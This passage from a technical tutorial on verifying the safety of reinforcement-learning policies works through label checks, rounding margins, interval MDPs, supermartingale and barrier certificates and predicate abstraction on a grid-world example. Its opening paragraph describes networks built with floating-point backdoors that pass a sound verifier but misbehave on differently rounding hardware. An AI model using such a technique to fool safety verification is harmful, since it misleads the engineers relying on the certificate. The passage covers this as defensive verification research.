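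That attack used adversarial images on an ordinary network. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, instead built networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier calculated. Szász and colleagues then showed that even a verifier that is sound for the exact network can be fooled. They designed networks with backdoors, which behave well in exact arithmetic and in some deployments but give wrong answers in an environment that rounds or orders the operations differently. According to slides from the car-parts company Continental (2026), a new verifier accounts for the order of operations and can bound the errors behind such backdoors. The work was still unpublished in February 2026.

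The label check avoids much of this problem because it runs the actual program, so its result already includes the rounding errors. If the machine, the software and the order of operations are the same at deployment, the scores will be the same. This is a good reason to run the check on the device that will run the policy, with the same code for encoding the cell and carrying out the move. A check on the developer's computer would miss a backdoor that appears only on that device.

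If the policy has to run on several machines, the engineer can require a margin between the scores. Suppose that rounding can shift any score by at most *e* on each machine. If the best safe action leads every unsafe action by more than 4*e* in the check, it will lead them on every machine, because its lead in exact arithmetic is at least the measured lead minus 2*e*, and rounding on another machine can reduce that lead by at most 2*e* more.

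For the lake network, each score is the sum of 64 products and a bias. If the absolute values of these 65 numbers add up to 10, rounding in this last layer can shift the score by at most about 0.00004, whatever order the machine adds them in. The required margin for this layer is then 0.00016. In the example at (1,2), the score for down is 0.4 higher than the score for right. That is about 2,500 times the required margin, which should leave plenty of room for errors from the earlier layers.

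Jia and Rinard warn against relying on an arbitrary margin. An attacker can multiply all the scores by ten million, which makes any lead look large but enlarges the rounding errors by the same factor. The margin therefore has to come from an error bound for the actual weights. They also describe eliminating the errors by restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large enough, every machine can round its result to the same multiple. The drawback for a policy is that coarser scores produce more ties.

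SafeAdapt is more vulnerable to rounding errors than the label check, because its theorem assumes that the bounds from IBP are sound, and programs normally compute those bounds with rounded numbers too. IBP also relies on functions that never decrease. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a function used in some networks, never decreases in exact arithmetic but can decrease in 32-bit arithmetic. One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On a small map, it is simpler to rerun the label check on the final weights, which takes eight runs of the network and doesn't depend on the box.

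### The full list

The source policy and the IBP bounds matter only for SafeAdapt. The other assumptions apply to the label check as well.

| Assumption | How to check it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | Generate the full list, and make sure that each label holds for every real situation it represents | The program misses situations in which the policy may be unsafe |
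| Every critical state has a safe action | Look for empty safe action sets | No policy can pass |
| The source policy passes the test | Run the test before computing the box | SafeAdapt finds no box and stops |
| Deployment is greedy | Read the code that chooses the action | The policy can draw an unsafe action at random |
| The labels are correct and complete | Try every action if outcomes are fixed; otherwise examine the environment's rules | An unsafe policy can pass |
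| The model includes every possible outcome | Compare recorded transitions with the model | The vehicle can leave the safe set although every decision passed |
| The environment does not change | Record the map's version and repeat the check after changes | The certificate describes an environment that no longer exists |
| The policy sees the true state | Measure sensor errors and check every cell that fits each reading | The policy makes a move that is safe somewhere else |
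| The policy has no memory | Inspect the network, or include the memory in the state | The policy may act differently on a later visit to the same state |
| No unsafe action ties for the top score | Require a strict lead for the best safe action | The tie-breaking rule may select the unsafe action |
| The IBP bounds allow for rounding | Round the bounds outwards, or run the label check on the final weights | The box may contain an unsafe policy |
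| The deployed program computes what the engineer checked | Run the check on the deployed system, or require a margin above the rounding error | A different action may score highest after deployment |

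## What happens to the guarantee when actions have random outcomes?

A deterministic certificate can still hold when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the vehicle's engine sometimes fails to respond, so that accelerating either raises the speed by 1 or leaves it unchanged. All 16 states in the largest safe set stay safe, because braking still works in each of them. The labels don't change either, because wherever accelerating is safe, keeping the speed is safe too. A policy that passed the check with a reliable engine therefore still passes, however often the engine fails. Unreliable brakes, however, would shrink the safe set to the five states in which the vehicle is standing still.

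### Possible outcomes and their probabilities

A proof of zero risk needs a complete list of the outcomes each action can have, but not their probabilities.

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, work out how far this independence from the probabilities extends when a model gives only a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each transition. They call a model stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, yes-or-no questions, such as whether a policy is certain to reach a goal eventually, have the same answers as in an ordinary MDP.

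If the interval for a transition's probability runs from zero to a positive number, the transition may not exist. A proof of safety can handle this by assuming that every doubtful transition exists. But a proof that the policy will reach its goal can't rely on a transition that may be missing. For example, the best policy for slippery ice, described below, presses left in the start cell and waits to slide down. If the ice might not be slippery, the player might stay at the start forever.

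### The lake with slippery ice

*Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop and Gallagher, 2020) describes the game's slipping rule. By default, the player slips with probability 2/3, so it goes in the chosen direction or either perpendicular direction with probability 1/3 each. A move or slip against the edge still leaves the player in place.

An action can take the player in any direction except backwards, so the player can be certain of avoiding an adjacent hole only by choosing the direction directly away from it. Seven of the eight critical cells have one adjacent hole and exactly one safe action, but cell (1,2) has a hole on each side and no safe action. The number of unsafe actions rises from nine to 25 of the 44. Because cell (1,2) has no safe action, every policy now fails the label check, and SafeAdapt's theorem, which assumes a safe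 action in every critical state, doesn't apply.

The algorithm for the largest safe set shows how far the trouble at (1,2) spreads. In this chart, a number gives the round that removes the cell, and a dot marks a cell that stays:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0      .       .       .       .
row 1      5       H       1       H
row 2      4       3       2       H
row 3      H       4       5       G
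```

The first round removes (1,2). In (2,2), the player has to press left, away from the hole, but may slide up into (1,2), so the second round removes (2,2). The third removes (2,1), where the only safe action is down, which may lead to (2,2). The fourth removes (2,0) and (3,1), because their only safe actions may lead to (2,1). The fifth removes (1,0), because the player may slide from there into (2,0). It also removes (3,2), which touches no hole and is next to the goal, because every action there may lead to (2,2) or (3,1).

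Only the top row and the goal are left. In each of the row's four cells, up is the only action that cannot take the player down a row. A policy that always selects up in these cells has a deterministic certificate. The player slides back and forth along the edge until the run times out, without falling in or reaching the goal.

On this map, every policy that can reach the goal also has some chance of falling in, because every route to the goal leaves the top row, and no policy can rule out a fall from the cells below it.

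Making slips rarer doesn't change this. Bishop and Gallagher lowered the slip probability to 0.1 on a larger map to make the game easier. On the 4 × 4 map, the same change would not add any cells to the safe set, because the possible outcomes would be the same.

### The risk of trying to reach the goal

Once zero risk is out of reach or useless, the engineer can calculate how likely a violation is. The usual goal-seeking policy for slippery ice makes these moves:

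```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
row 0    left    up      up      up
row 1    left    H       left    H
row 2    up      down    left    H
row 3    H       right   down    G
```

Many of the policy's actions point away from the goal, because the player presses away from a hole and relies on slipping to make progress. As before, x(s) is the probability that a run from cell *s* ever ends in a hole, and it equals the average of x over the possible next cells.

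A player in the top row or the left column can't fall in directly and is certain to reach (2,1) eventually. These cells therefore all have the same risk as (2,1), which we can call *r*. Five equations remain, each multiplied by 3 to remove the fractions:

- (2,1): 3r = x(3,1) + r + x(2,2)
- (3,1): 3x(3,1) = x(3,2) + r + x(3,1)
- (3,2): 3x(3,2) = x(3,2) + x(3,1) + 0
- (2,2): 3x(2,2) = r + x(1,2) + x(3,2)
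- (1,2): 3x(1,2) = 1 + r + x(2,2)

The 0 is the goal and the 1 is the hole to the left of (1,2). The third equation gives x(3,2) = x(3,1)/2, and with the second this gives x(3,1) = 2r/3 and x(3,2) = r/3. The first then gives x(2,2) = 4r/3, and the fourth gives x(1,2) = 8r/3. Substituting these into the last equation gives 8r = 1 + r + 4r/3, so r = 3/17. The risks are:

```
         col 0   col 1   col 2   col 3
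row 0    3/17    3/17    3/17    3/17
row 1    3/17    H       8/17    H
row 2    3/17    3/17    4/17    H
row 3    H       2/17    1/17    G
```

From the start, the player falls in with probability 3/17, about 18%, and reaches the goal with probability 14/17, about 82%. The probability of falling in matches the 0.18 that Gross and colleagues calculated for their trained policy with COOL-MC. No policy reaches the goal more often. The equations ignore the game's limit of 100 moves. A run lasts about 49 moves on average, but the limit cuts some runs short, so both probabilities are a little lower in the actual game.

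This is still a proof, since 3/17 is exact for this policy and model. But unlike the proof of zero risk, it depends on the probabilities. If the slip probability were 0.1, the same policy with up instead of left at (1,2) would fall in about once in 3,250 runs. It would also need hundreds of moves to reach the goal, because it makes progress only when it slips.

The goal-seeking policy takes the safe action in all seven critical cells that have one. If an engineer had left (1,2) out of the label check, the policy would have passed with a perfect score despite its 18% risk.

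### How risk builds up

In the earlier example, a risk of one in 1,000 per step gave a total risk of about 63% over 1,000 steps. To keep the total below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in 100,000.

On the lake, the risk accumulates over repeated trips. A trip begins when the player slides from the start cell down to (1,0), and it ends at the goal, in a hole or back in the top row. Equations like those above give a 1/28 chance of falling in during a trip and a 1/6 chance of reaching the goal. Otherwise, about 80% of the time, the player returns to the top row and can try again. A policy could limit its risk by making a fixed number of trips and then pressing up for good:

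| Trips allowed | Falls in | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 4% | 17% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 12% | 56% |
| 10 | 16% | 74% |
| No limit | 18% | 82% |

Someone who accepts a 5% risk would allow one trip. The policy then has to count its trips, so the count becomes part of the state that the program checks.

Limiting the risk of each action gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting the risk of the whole run. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation within a given number of steps if the policy takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The paper's shield allows every action whose risk is at most ε. If every action in a state has a risk above ε, the paper calls the state dangerous, and the shield allows only the safest action.

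Suppose the lake has such a shield with a threshold of 2% and no limit on the number of steps. Pressing left in the start cell leads to (1,0) a third of the time, and from there a player who tries only to stay safe falls in with probability 1/28. The risk of pressing left is therefore 1/84, about 1.2%, so the shield allows it. Every cell below the top row is dangerous, but the goal-seeking policy already takes the safest action in each of them. The shield therefore never intervenes, and the player falls in on 18% of runs.

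The per-action calculation assumes that a player who gets back to the top row stays there, but the goal-seeking policy goes down again about five times per run on average. To limit the risk of a whole run, the engineer has to calculate that risk for the finished policy on the Markov chain that policy induces, as COOL-MC does.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

The calculation so far assumes known probabilities. If engineers have to estimate them from records, they can use an interval Markov decision process (MDP). *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) describes this as a set of MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities. PRISM and Storm can solve such a model for the worst case using robust value iteration, which at every step assigns the worst next states as much probability as the intervals allow.

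Suppose we estimate from records of the lake that the probability of sliding to each side is between 0.30 and 0.35, so the intended move has a probability between 0.30 and 0.40. At (1,2), the goal-seeking policy chooses left, toward a hole. In the worst case, the probability of entering the hole is 0.40, and the probabilities of entering the cells above and below are 0.30 each. Solving the equations with the worst-case probabilities in every cell gives a risk of at most 26%.

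But the ice is presumably equally slippery everywhere. If a single sliding probability applies to every cell and to both sides, the worst value in the interval is 0.35 and the risk is at most 19%. The higher bound comes from letting the probability vary from cell to cell to produce the worst case. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) avoids this by writing transition probabilities as formulas with shared parameters and estimating those parameters. It reports substantially tighter estimates than with separate intervals. Sharing parameters also requires less data. At 95% confidence, an interval 0.05 wide takes roughly 1,400 observed moves in total with a shared parameter, but that many for each of the policy's 11 moves with separate intervals.

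Guarantees of this kind are called probably approximately correct, or PAC, and they involve two probabilities: the bound on the risk, such as 19%, and the confidence that the intervals contain the true values. Even at 95% confidence, the records may be misleading and the true risk may exceed the bound. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds after any number of observed transitions, so engineers can calculate a bound on a policy's worst-case performance early and improve it as more data arrive.

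Records alone still can't prove zero risk. If an outcome never occurs in them, the interval for its probability runs from zero to a small positive number, which makes the model unstable in the sense of Bahmani and colleagues.

### Intervals for a policy that samples its actions

Intervals can also describe the policy instead of the environment. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, verify policies that draw their actions at random in environments with known, deterministic dynamics. Positions and speeds vary continuously there, so a program can't run the network in every state. Their method has four steps:

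1. Group nearby states into regions.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each action within a region, using an optimization program that encodes the network.
3. Split any region in which these bounds are too far apart.
4. Follow the regions for *k* steps and calculate the highest possible probability of failure.

The result is an upper bound on the failure probability from any permitted starting state. It needs no confidence level because the calculation covers all the states in each region rather than a sample. However, it applies only to the first *k* steps, and *k* in the experiments was typically the largest value the program could handle in three hours.

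Bacci and Parker tested policies that keep a ball bouncing, follow another car without hitting it, and balance a pendulum. The bounds depended heavily on the shape of the regions and on how finely the program split them:

| Task | Steps | Lowest upper bound | Highest upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ball, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Following a car | 7 | 0.031 | 0.62 |
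| Pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The same ball task therefore got a bound of 63% with one set of regions and 0% with another. A high bound may reflect the choice of regions more than the policy. For the car, the lowest bound took about two and a half hours to compute, and it still allows a crash in 3% of runs after only seven steps.

Bacci and Parker call the ball policy fully safe, but its failure probability of 0 may be rounded. If it is exactly 0, no sequence of actions could make the ball stop within 20 steps, because a softmax policy can take any action. Any other policy would then be equally safe over that period.

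### Bounds from test runs

Without a usable model, an engineer can still run the policy and count violations. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) starts this way, then extends the result to a policy that nobody has run yet.

The first step is to run a base policy *N* times. If no run violates the safety property, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where

β = (1 − ε)^N

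With β = 0.05, this is the calculation behind the rule of three. A similar formula covers records that include some violations.

The second step compares the new policy with the base policy. The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and their outcomes. Changing the policy changes only the probabilities of the actions. If no action in any state becomes more than α times as likely, a run of *T* steps becomes at most α^T times as likely. The total probability of all the unsafe runs therefore satisfies

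ε_new ≤ ε_base × α^T

The proof assumes nothing about the environment except that it stays the same. To enforce the limit, SPoRt replaces the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest permitted ones.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Cloete and colleagues ran the base policy about 10,000 times, for at most 21 steps each, and obtained ε_base = 0.009 with β = 10⁻⁷, a one in ten million chance that the runs were misleading. If no run had failed, ε_base would have been about 0.0016, so some must have failed.

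Even so, the bound grew quickly with α. At α = 1.12 it had reached 0.1, and the robot got to the goal only 2.1% sooner. At about α = 1.25 it reached 1, which made it uninformative. Over the lake's 100 moves, α = 1.05 would multiply the base risk by about 131.

SPoRt's bound was also far too pessimistic. Cloete and colleagues trained a policy under these limits with α = 100, which made the robot about 14% faster. A bound calculated afterwards from 1,000 test runs was still only about 0.025. SPoRt's formula is useful mainly when engineers need a bound before anyone runs the new policy. If they can test the policy safely, for example in a simulator, the test gives a much better estimate.

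The formula doesn't help with switching from sampling to greedy deployment either. An action that the base policy takes with probability 1/2 would then have probability 1, so α would be at least 2 and α^21 would be more than two million.

*PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) also uses runs from a simulator, which has to report a cost for unsafe behaviour at each step. It searches for a region of states that the policy does not leave, by considering the worst next state for each state in the region. This resembles finding the largest safe set, but the search uses only the next states that occurred in the sampled runs. The method therefore guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the total cost of a run within the region stays below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − ε.

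### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. An example is the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, never borrows, and plays only fair or unfavorable games. The gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten dollars, because a higher chance would make the expected amount more than one dollar.

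The lake's table of risks works in the same way. Dividing every risk by 3/17 gives the start cell the value 1, cell (1,2) the value 8/3, and a hole, where the risk is 1, the value 17/3. The average value over the next cells never exceeds the current value. A player who falls in has gone from 1 to 17/3, and the probability of doing so is at most 3/17, however long the run lasts.

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, extend this idea to continuous states. They look for a function V that satisfies four conditions:

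- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the target region, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value falls by at least some fixed positive amount at each step.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches the target without entering the unsafe region with probability at least *p*. The third condition limits the risk, as in the gambling example. The fourth prevents the system from wandering forever without reaching the target, which the lake's table alone does not rule out.

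A neural network represents V, and a second program checks it. The checker places a grid over the state space and tests a stricter version of the fourth condition at the grid points, with a margin that covers the states between them. It checks the second and third conditions by bounding V over whole grid cells. When it finds a violation, training resumes with that violation as an example. Because the final check covers every state, the guarantee has no confidence level attached. If the check never succeeds, the program returns "unknown".

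With a limit of three hours, Žikelić and colleagues proved success probabilities of at least 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for a collision-avoidance task. For policies that had received little training, searching for a certificate without changing the policy failed on all three tasks. When the program could also repair the policy by changing it, it proved 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

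These guarantees have no time limit, an advantage over methods that allow a small error at each step. Žikelić and colleagues point out that statistical shields are unsuitable for long runs because their errors accumulate from state to state.

Other researchers have since improved the certificates. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) shows in an example that adding neurons can bring the bound closer to the true probability. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that change continuously instead of in steps, and checks the certificate with interval bound propagation. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) aims to train the controller and its certificate together for these continuous systems.

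The proof by Žikelić and colleagues still requires the dynamics and the exact distribution of the random disturbances. If the real disturbances are larger, the 90% figure may be wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues more broadly that methods that build verification into training need an accurate model of whatever affects safety, need known and differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large problems.

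This type of certificate also can't prove that the risk is zero. In the unsafe region, V must reach 10 for a 90% guarantee, 100 for 99% and 1,000 for 99.9%, and it would have to be infinite for 100%. Žikelić and colleagues therefore exclude p = 1 whenever there is an unsafe region, even if the system can never enter it. To prove that the system can't enter it, an engineer has to return to the list of possible outcomes.

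## What happens when there are too many states to list?

Both exact checks need a list of states, which can grow much faster than the environment's apparent size. When the list is too long, a proof has to cover many states at once. Several methods do this, but each can fail to reach an answer even when the policy is safe.

### How fast the list grows

An agent and two moving obstacles on a 5 × 5 grid, as in Avoidance, have 25³ = 15,625 possible combinations of positions. Each additional obstacle multiplies that number by 25, so there are about 244 million combinations (25⁶) with five obstacles and about 2.4 quadrillion (25¹¹) with ten.

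COOL-MC took about three milliseconds per state to build its collision model. At that speed, 244 million states would take more than eight days, and the check already failed at three million states on the laptop used in that experiment. The number of transitions per state also grows with the number of obstacles. If each obstacle can stay where it is or step in four directions, two obstacles give up to 25 possible next states for each action, and five give up to 3,125.

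The label check can handle many more states because it doesn't use transitions and doesn't need to store each state after checking it. A network the size of the lake network needs about 10,000 operations per run. A processor that performs ten billion operations a second would therefore check the 244 million states in about four minutes, but would need about 75 years with ten obstacles.

In Poisoned Apple, the number of states depends on whether the certificate has to cover one layout or all of them. Across all layouts, the player can be in any of 25 cells, and each of the other 24 can be empty or hold a good or a poisoned apple, which gives 25 × 3²⁴ possible inputs, about 7 × 10¹². In a fixed layout with *k* apples, only the player's position and the set of remaining apples can change, so there are at most 25 × 2^k states, or 800 with five apples.

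A certificate for this layout covers those 800 inputs and none of the other seven trillion. If somebody moves one apple, the old and new lists share only the states in which that apple is already gone, about half of each list, and the engineer has to check the rest of the new one.

The alternative is to certify every layout in advance. At the speed assumed above, the 5 × 5 grid would take one processor about 82 days, which is feasible if many processors share the work. A 6 × 6 grid has 36 × 3³⁵ inputs and would take about 57,000 years. The program can't save time by ignoring distant apples, because the network's choice can depend on every cell in the grid, even though whether a move is unsafe depends only on the cell the player steps into.

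### Grouping states by predicates

Many states differ only in ways that don't affect safety. Suppose the road is longer, and the vehicle would crash at cell 1,000 instead of cell 5. It starts at rest in cell 0, and its network has learned to accelerate in every cell below 990 and brake from cell 990 on. With four speeds, there are 4,000 states.

A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about a state, such as "*x* is at least 990". States with the same answers to all the predicates form a group, and the program works with these groups instead of single states. It draws an arrow from one group to another if the policy's action in at least one state of the first group can lead into the second. Every real run follows a chain of arrows, so if no chain leads from the starting group to a crash, the policy is safe.

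Suppose the predicates divide the states into "far" (below cell 990), "near" (990 to 999) and "crash". The program has to draw an arrow from "near" to "crash", because a vehicle in cell 999 at speed 3 would crash even while braking. No run from the start reaches cell 999 at that speed, but that state belongs to "near", so the proof fails even though the policy is safe.

Adding the predicate "x + 2v is at most 999" fixes this. A vehicle arriving from the far group is at cell 992 or earlier and has a speed of at most 3, so x + 2v is at most 998. Braking from speed *v* then moves it *v* − 1 cells and lowers its speed by 1, which changes x + 2v by (v − 1) − 2 = v − 3. This is never positive, and nothing changes once the vehicle has stopped. So x + 2v stays at or below 999, and the vehicle never reaches cell 1,000. The proof uses only two groups and would be just as short for a road with a million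 cells.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) introduced this method for neural policies. The hard part is finding the arrows. For each possible arrow, the program uses an SMT solver, a tool that determines whether a set of constraints has a solution, to look for a state in the first group where the network picks an action that leads into the second. The constraints have to describe the whole network, with two cases for every hidden unit. To save time, the program first lets the whole-number variables take any real value, so it can use a faster solver designed for networks. If this easier problem has no solution, there is no arrow.

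One study tested policies with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units on four kinds of planning problem. Listing the reachable states took less than a second per policy on Racetrack, where a car must not hit a wall, but exhausted the 4 GB of available memory on all the other problems.

Grouping worked well on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving stacked blocks in which having too many blocks on the table is unsafe. A move can fail, and each failure raises the cost of moving that block. Once its predicates distinguished everything except these costs, the program proved that the policies it could handle were safe. On Racetrack, grouping didn't help, because the program proved nothing safe until every state had its own group.

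The number of predicates also affects the running time. With very few, each group covers a large part of the network's input space, which slows the solver. With too many, the number of groups explodes, just as the number of states does.

In these experiments, people had chosen the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice. Their program starts with no predicates and searches for a chain of arrows that ends in an unsafe group. It then tries to reproduce the chain with real states. If this works, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the program adds predicates that rule out that chain and searches again.

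An attempt can fail because the environment doesn't allow one of the moves, or because the network would have chosen a different one. For example, if the dividing line on the road were at cell 980 instead of 990, the group beyond it would include both cells where the network accelerates and cells where it brakes. A chain of arrows could then show the vehicle accelerating all the way to cell 998, although the real vehicle would have started braking by then. When the network would have chosen a different move, the program finds a state in the group where the network does choose the required action, and adds predicates that separate that state from the one where the attempt failed.

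Vinzent and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with the right answer, because there are finitely many states and each round separates at least two that were previously in the same group. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. With a limit of 12 hours, their main version proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found unsafe runs for six, and reached no verdict on the other seven. On one Blocksworld problem with six blocks, the proof took about four minutes for the smallest network and 99 minutes for the largest. A larger network makes the solver's problem harder, whereas it only makes each run slower when a program lists states.

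The general-purpose model checker nuXmv proved none of the 27 policies safe, although it found some of the unsafe runs faster. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a later version of the method that can also prove upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation.

### The gaps between grid points

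If positions and speeds can take any value, there are infinitely many states. Checking the network at each point of a fine grid proves nothing about the states in between.

Suppose a network has a single input *x* between 0 and 1, and a program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At all 11 points, the safe action's score is 0.3 higher than the unsafe one's. Now add three hidden units to the network, with the combined output

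ReLU(100(x − 0.44)) − 2 × ReLU(100(x − 0.45)) + ReLU(100(x − 0.46))

This expression is zero except between 0.44 and 0.46, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If the network subtracts it from the safe action's score, the results at the 11 grid points stay the same, but at x = 0.45 the unsafe action now scores 0.7 higher than the safe one.

The grid check becomes a proof if the engineer can bound how fast the lead changes. Suppose the lead changes by at most *L* for each unit of *x*. Every input is within 0.05 of a grid point, so the lead is at least 0.3 − 0.05*L* everywhere, which is positive if *L* is less than 6. The three extra units have a slope of 100, so a proof with a lead of 0.3 at every grid point would need points less than 0.006 apart. With four inputs, the grid would need roughly 800 million points, assuming the same bound holds when all four change at once.

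A program can calculate a valid *L* from the weights, for example by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change. The result is often far larger than the true rate of change, so the check can fail even when the policy is safe. The supermartingale certificates described earlier use a grid with a margin of this kind.

### Verifying whole regions of inputs

A program can check a whole region of inputs at once, which avoids leaving gaps. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. The region contains every sensor reading the situation could produce, allowing for noise, and the property to check is that the network never chooses "forward" in that region.

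Interval bound propagation works here too, but unlike in SafeAdapt, the weights are fixed and each input has an interval. If the resulting score bounds for the safe and unsafe actions overlap, the result is inconclusive. Suppose the safe action scores *x* + 0.2 and the unsafe action scores *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. The safe action always scores higher, but the bounds overlap because its lowest score is 0.2 and the unsafe action's highest is 1. The program can then split the region and check each piece. Pieces narrower than 0.2 are enough for a proof, so repeated halving gives a proof with eight pieces. If ten inputs each had to be divided into eight pieces, there would be about a billion regions. Tighter methods keep track of how both scores depend on *x*. In this example, they would calculate that the difference is always 0.2 without splitting the region.

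Other programs search for an unsafe input directly. Once the program fixes which ReLU units output zero, the rest of the network is linear and easy to analyze. But the lake network has 128 hidden units, which gives 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸. A good solver rules out most of them without trying each one, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general algorithm. If the program finds an unsafe input, a single run of the network can confirm it.

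Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that region verification can find unsafe inputs that testing misses. They trained more than 250 policies to steer an agent around obstacles in a simulated world called Particle World, and selected the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials. The verifier still found unsafe inputs for all five, and none of the hundreds of policies they analyzed was safe for every input.

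By the rule of three, 100 clean trials only show that the failure rate is below about 3%. Corsi and colleagues measured collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% for the same five policies without a shield.

Like the label check, region verification usually covers only single decisions, so it can fail a policy because of an input that no run ever produces. To find out whether a run can produce that input, the program would have to follow the vehicle or robot over many steps. It can do so by chaining copies of the network, one per step, but this quickly requires too much computation. In Vinzent and colleagues' 2022 experiments, the solver got no further than seven steps on any problem except Racetrack, even with a 12-hour limit.

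### Two meanings of enumeration

On the lake, exact enumeration means listing the states and running the network in each. In research on neural networks, "enumeration" can also mean computing the set of all inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues define this set as

Γ = {x ∈ X | f(x) ∈ Y}

where X is the region of inputs, f is the network and Y is the set of unsafe outputs. If X is a short list of cells, Γ is simply the list of cells that fail the label check. If the inputs are continuous, Γ usually contains infinitely many points, and a program has to describe it as a collection of flat-sided regions.

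Such a map gives an engineer much more information than a yes or no. *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) points out that a policy can fail verification because of one small unsafe region or because of violations throughout its input space.

But computing the map exactly is #P-hard. This class covers problems that ask how many solutions there are, which is at least as hard as asking whether there is one. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison on VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, with figures from an earlier paper:

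| Method | Share of the unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 seconds |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 seconds |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 seconds |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 seconds |

The exact method took an hour and three quarters, about 500 times as long as PREMAP. On larger networks, exact methods often break the unsafe region into so many pieces that they run out of memory. The approximate methods slow down too. On Dubin's rejoin, another task, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 78.7% of the unsafe region.

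These approximate maps are useful for finding and repairing faults, but they can't replace a certificate. A map that contains 90.8% of the unsafe region misses almost a tenth of it, so inputs outside the map may still be unsafe. A certificate needs an outer bound, a region that contains every unsafe input and probably some safe ones. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that compute such bounds, but say that these methods still don't scale well to large policies. An outer bound can also be so loose that it includes most of the safe inputs.

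Corsi and colleagues use a fast approximate map without giving up the guarantee. They first run ε-ProVe, a sampling-based method, to divide the inputs into apparently safe and unsafe regions. They then check every apparently safe region with Marabou, a sound and complete verifier, and reclassify any region that fails. The policy runs alone in the regions that pass, and a shield monitors it everywhere else.

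This matters because Corsi and colleagues' shield was slow. Running it at every step had an overhead of 31 to 40 times, although it changed at most 11% of the actions. But in Particle World the map contained about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and checking at every step whether the current input was in one of them would have used up much of the time saved. They therefore merged neighbouring regions into larger ones, which makes the shield run a little more often than necessary.

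### Barrier functions

Region verification covers infinitely many states but only one decision. A barrier function extends the proof to whole runs. It assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions:

- The number is at most some limit β in every starting state.
- The number is above β in every unsafe state.
- If the number is at most β, it is still at most β after the policy's next action.

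A run that starts at or below β can then never reach an unsafe state, by the same induction as for the largest safe set.

The expression x + 2v from the long road is a barrier function with β = 999. It is 0 at the start and at least 1,000 after a crash. If the expression is at most 999, neither accelerating below cell 990 nor braking beyond it can raise the value above 999. This remains true if the vehicle's position and speed can be any real numbers. Accelerating from just below 990 takes the vehicle to a position below 993 with a speed of at most 3, so x + 2v is below 999, and braking still never increases it. This short proof therefore covers infinitely many states and runs of any length.

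This proof leaves no risk, unlike the supermartingale certificates for random systems. If an action has several possible outcomes, the third condition has to hold for each one.

For most systems, nobody can find a barrier function by hand. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, train a second network to represent the function, V. To prove that the system also reaches its goal, they add an idea from Lyapunov functions, which behave like energy that a system gradually loses. Outside the goal, wherever V is at most β, it must fall by at least a fixed amount ε at every step. Since V can't fall forever, the system must eventually reach the goal.

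As with the supermartingale certificates, training and checking alternate. Mandal and colleagues train the policy and V together. Whenever Marabou finds a state that violates a condition, they add nearby states to the training data and resume training. The proof is complete when Marabou finds no more violations.

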